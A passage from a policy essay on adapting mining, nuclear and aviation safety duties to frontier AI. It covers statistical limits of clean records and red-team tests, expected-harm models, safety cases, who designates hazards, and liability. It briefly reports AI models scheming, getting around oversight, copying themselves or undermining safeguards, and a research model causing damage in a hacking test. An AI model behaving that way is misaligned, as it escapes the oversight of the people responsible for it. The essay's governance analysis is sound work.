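The opposing argument is that slow harm gives people time to respond. Moody's describes the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will spread over decades, as earlier technologies did, which leaves time to deal with problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The history of black lung in Queensland supports both sides, because the state eventually tightened its rules, but only after miners had breathed too much dust for years.

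Kasirzadeh describes how a catastrophe could happen, but there is little evidence yet of how likely it is. Lost trust is much harder to measure than dust, and AI is only one of its causes. It would be difficult to write a legal duty to prevent society from becoming fragile, or to tell which company had broken that duty. A government could more easily require companies to report particular harms, such as deaths linked to chatbots, and have one body add them up across companies and years.

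## Whether these duties can work for advanced AI

A mine operator knows most of the ways the mine could kill people and controls the place where the deaths would happen. A company that develops advanced AI knows less about how its models could fail, and strangers may be using them all over the world. Any law that applies the older duties to AI has to address both differences. It also has to specify what evidence of safety is good enough, since a long record without disasters, the oldest kind of evidence, is of very little use here.

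### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that frontier models have been in use for several years without a disaster. Let p be the chance that a model causes one in a year, counting all copies of the model together. If the years are independent, the chance of no disasters in n model-years is (1 − p)^n. A statistician who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

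(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of p the answer is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show from experience alone that the rate is below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, a clean record would have to cover

n = 3 ÷ (1/5,000) = 15,000 model-years

With 20 frontier models in use at any time, it would take 750 years without a disaster to show that the annual risk per model is below HSE's limit. Ten years without a disaster would give 200 model-years of data and an upper bound of 1.5% a year, 75 times the limit. The true rate might be far lower, but ten years of data would be too little to establish that.

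Counting copies separately does not help. If 15,000 copies of a model run for a year without a disaster, each copy probably causes fewer than one disaster in 5,000 years. With 15,000 copies running, that limit still allows up to three disasters a year.

The model-years are not really independent either, because developers use similar methods and data, and several models may share a weakness. Developers also replace their models often, and a good record for last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

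*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models react when their tools break down, shows how easily researchers can misread a record with no breakdowns. At the three rarest failure rates, none of the 90 sets of trials included a breakdown. There were too few trials to make one likely, so the results could not show how the model would have reacted.

### Evidence from tests and safeguards

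The rule of three is more useful for safeguards than for disasters because testers can make thousands of attempts to defeat a safeguard in a few days. If 3,000 attempts to get weapon instructions from a model all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 1 in 1,000 per attempt. However, at that rate an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also holds only if attackers use the same methods as the testers, but a good attacker looks for methods the testers missed.

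*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how much a test result should change someone's mind about rare harms. Suppose a developer claims that its model does harm once in 10,000 tests, and a critic claims once in 5,000. If 520 tests (the number in one of the paper's examples) produce no harm, that result is only 1.05 times as likely if the developer is right as if the critic is. One harmful result among the 520 would be 1.9 times as likely if the critic is right. A single failure is much stronger evidence than 520 successes, though neither settles the argument.

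Developers also need to know when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a method that uses the failures found so far to calculate an upper limit on the chance of finding a new one. Testing stops when this limit falls below a threshold set in advance, and the method controls the probability of stopping too early. In the simplest version, testers draw every input independently from the same distribution. This may fit ordinary customers' requests, but it does not fit those of a criminal who keeps adjusting a request until it works.

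Capability tests avoid some of these problems. If a model cannot help a biology student grow a virus, nobody has to estimate how many students might ask. Once it can, someone has to judge how often people will try to get that help and how well the safeguards will work.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Other industries express their limits as risks. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that a capability is only the source of a risk. The same hacking ability is less dangerous in a model with twenty vetted users than in one with a billion anonymous users.

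Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn companies' capability thresholds into common limits. For misuse, they estimate the expected harm from each kind of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. When an attack has several stages that must all succeed, P is the product of the chances for each stage, given success in the stages before it.

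In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each attempt has five stages, and each success costs the victims $1 million. If every stage has a 50% chance of success, P is 3.1% and the expected harm is $31 million a year. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the expected harm rises to $78 million, and at 70% it is $168 million. An error of ten percentage points in what the model adds at each stage can therefore double the estimated harm.

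The method then adjusts the harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and less for restricted access. It can be more than 1 for open release of the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safety features.

The results differed greatly between the three risks that Anterola and colleagues studied:

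- **Cyberattacks:** They could apply the method, but the attack volumes, success rates and release factors were their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. Even the damage from cybercrime without AI is uncertain. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- **Biological weapons:** They found too little evidence to support any number.
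- **AI that automates AI research:** They did not estimate harm. They propose a threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in the rate of AI progress, and say it covers the language of all three major companies' policies.

They also found that the companies' existing cyber thresholds differ. Google DeepMind's depends on additional expected harm, OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, and the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

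This work is useful for comparing companies, but it cannot yet show that a model is safe enough to release. It is weakest on biological weapons, one of the main reasons to worry about a catastrophe. Expected harm also includes the combined damage from many small attacks, so a model could add several billion dollars to the yearly cost of cybercrime without causing any single incident large enough to meet California's definition.

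One advantage of numerical models is that people can check some of their predictions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts ten times the usual damage while the yearly figures show no change, which would be a reason to review the model. This check works for cybercrime because it is common. Estimates of the rarest disasters, such as an attack expected once in 5,000 years, would still rest mainly on expert judgment.

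### Who is responsible at each stage

A mine has one operator and stays where it is. Several parties may control an AI model during its life, or copies of it.

| Stage | Who controls the model | Main difficulty for a safety duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and internal use | The developer | Outsiders may not know the model exists |
| Access through the developer's service | The developer, and businesses that build products on the model | Neither may know enough about the other's part |
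| Modification by another company | That company | It may not know the original model's weaknesses |
| Open release | Anyone with a copy | Nobody can recall all the copies |
| Theft | The thief | The thief will ignore the duty |

The developer is the obvious duty holder during training and internal use, but its own rules may not cover everything it does in those stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. It is debatable whether that wording covers a research model in a hacking test, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A legal duty could avoid this uncertainty by applying from the start of training.

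Businesses that build on a model should share responsibility with its developer. A company that connects a model to the valves of its chemical plant still has an operator's duties under COMAH. But it cannot examine how the developer trained the model, so the developer would have to tell the company about known failures.

After an open release, the developer can no longer monitor the model, correct every copy or switch it off. The last good opportunity to impose a duty is therefore before the release, and the assessment has to cover changes that other people could make to the model. Such an assessment is much harder to pass than one of the model as it stands. A developer that could not pass it might still be able to offer the model safely through its own service.

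Kierans and colleagues explain that nuclear operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm caused by third parties, such as thieves and saboteurs. They similarly want AI companies to keep clear responsibility for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. The case for this is strong when someone steals a model's weights, because the developer chose how to protect them. It is weaker when a customer misuses an ordinary ability, such as writing a persuasive letter, which the developer could not remove without ruining the product.

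The ways an AI model can fail are also less well known than the ways a mine can fail. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model designed for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its tests before deployment had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests and better monitoring. Mining law treats a failing control the same way, but a law cannot list in advance failures that nobody has seen, so it has to require developers to look for them.

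### Safety cases for AI

A safety case makes the developer responsible for that search. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write one before a major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent party would review it and pass it to whoever makes the decision, such as the company's board or a regulator. The reviewer would assume the model is unsafe unless the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

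Their sketch of a safety case has four parts:

1. **Scope:** the model, its safeguards and the people who may use it.
2. **Objectives:** what "safe enough" means.
3. **Arguments:** why the model meets the objectives.
4. **Evidence:** test results, expert opinions and other support for the arguments.

The sample objective is a chance below 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Showing this from experience would take 30 million model-years, so the sample argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. That argument will stop holding as models improve. Buhl and colleagues say that more capable models would need evidence either that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. They say nobody yet knows how to provide this evidence reliably.

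The sketch allows for one year of improvements after release in how people use the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. Beyond those limits, the developer must write a new safety case. The FAA faces a similar problem with modified aircraft. Boeing's assessment of MCAS, for example, did not keep up with the changes Boeing made to it.

A safety case would also fill a gap in California's law, which makes developers follow the thresholds they choose. Under the 2024 proposal, developers would also have to justify those thresholds. Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

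*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. One problem is that nobody has settled which hazards a safety case must cover, or who decides. An influential proposal by Clymer and others counts only catastrophes with "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". The paper asks how a model that has learned the wrong goal fits this definition. If the fault is a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale, a developer could leave it out of the safety case for a setting where it would kill 200 people, whereas mining law would require a plan for a hazard that could kill two.

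Feakins and colleagues also think that AI safety cases start too late. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Many AI safety cases rely mainly on whether testers can find anything wrong with a finished model. A fuller case would explain, for example, why the developer kept weapons research in the training data or removed it. The rule of three supports this criticism, since tests of a finished model are poor at detecting rare failures.

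Safety engineers accept that some risk will remain, and they expect a named duty holder to decide whether to tolerate it or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on a training method that reportedly reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining rate is tolerable for the model's task.

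One proposal is to apply the ALARP principle to dangers such as human extinction, which are so severe that even a tiny probability of them seems to outweigh everything else. Under *Edwards*, a duty holder may forgo a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. No cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a developer could never justify training a model that posed such a risk. ALARP therefore works only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

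On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", which is weaker than requiring them. The guidelines apply during training, so they partly address the complaint that safety cases start too late, but they do not cover the use or release of a finished model.

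The guidelines call for staff to record objections before a training run and for senior leaders to approve it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the approvers are the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He welcomes the guidelines' list of measures but doubts that completing them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

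OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI is still approving its own work, whereas an offshore operator needs a regulator to accept its safety case.

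### Who should designate the hazards

Developers know their models best and can add a hazard to their lists the same day, but they also pay for the precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability is the most doubtful of these five conditions, because a risk can be just as severe when nobody can measure it. In that version, a model's ability to copy itself or undermine its safeguards did not yet qualify for the main category, so OpenAI put both in a research category while it worked on tests for them.

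*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. A developer could then discount a danger because a rival's model offers the same help. If every company did this, they could all release models that help with weapons, and none of the models would count as unique. California's exclusion for information available elsewhere avoids this problem because it does not count rival models as a source.

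Legislators can impose duties on every developer and do not sell the models themselves, though companies lobby them. But they act slowly and seldom have the expertise to judge a new capability. A regulator can act faster and hire specialists, but it may still depend on the companies it regulates for information, as the FAA did, or face political pressure to favour one company or punish another.

An independent panel can bring in expertise that the regulator lacks. Under English reservoir law, panel engineers carry out inspections, and the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. A panel's independence depends on its members, and many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027. It could give developers common tests,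 but its founders would share an interest in keeping the standards inexpensive to meet.

No single party combines expertise, independence and speed, so it makes sense to divide the job. The legislature could choose a simple trigger that brings a model under the law without anyone having to judge its danger, as tonnage thresholds do for chemical sites. It could also set a minimum list of hazards. The developer would have to search for others, and the regulator could add to the list on a panel's advice. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules could fit this arrangement if someone outside the company also checked the tests.

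A regulator should be able to add a hazard quickly and take more time over removing one, because wrongly adding a hazard wastes developers' time and money on unnecessary assessments, while wrongly leaving one out may mean that nobody is looking for the danger. A right of appeal, like the reservoir owner's, would limit the damage from bad decisions.

### What nuclear regulation can teach

Nuclear technology is probably the most common comparison in this debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is also much harder to detect than uranium, and AI changes quickly. Private companies lead its development, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

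Many of these objections concern weapons treaties and proposals for an international AI agency. They are weaker against domestic rules for nuclear power stations, which some of the reviewed works use as a model. One such proposal would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, as nuclear operators must. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no comparable method yet exists for a model with trillions of interacting numbers. Developers therefore could not honestly claim to have shown that they met limits copied from the nuclear rules.

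Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison also shows what would not work. Nuclear regulation has failures to learn from. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance masked "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". An AI developer could similarly write a long safety case that avoids discussing the most worrying test result.

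### Relying on liability and insurance

Another approach is to make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide how to prevent it. Courts do not need a list of hazards or a fifty-person threshold, and they can consider a single death. They can also require more than the industry's usual practice. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lacked it.

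Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent a disaster when the damage would exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for society but only $50 million for the developer. A safeguard that halves the risk for $100 million a year would save society an average of $500 million a year but save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

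Nuclear law has the same problem. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. This lets victims receive compensation quickly, but it does not limit the size of the accident. Similarly, Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected damage from AI training if the company could and did pay for all of it, but not if the damage might be unbounded.

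Compulsory insurance would help with smaller claims, because an insurer that handles many of them can charge careless companies more. For a rare catastrophe, the insurer would have as little evidence as the regulator. Without a long operating record to base a price on, it might exclude the catastrophe from the policy.
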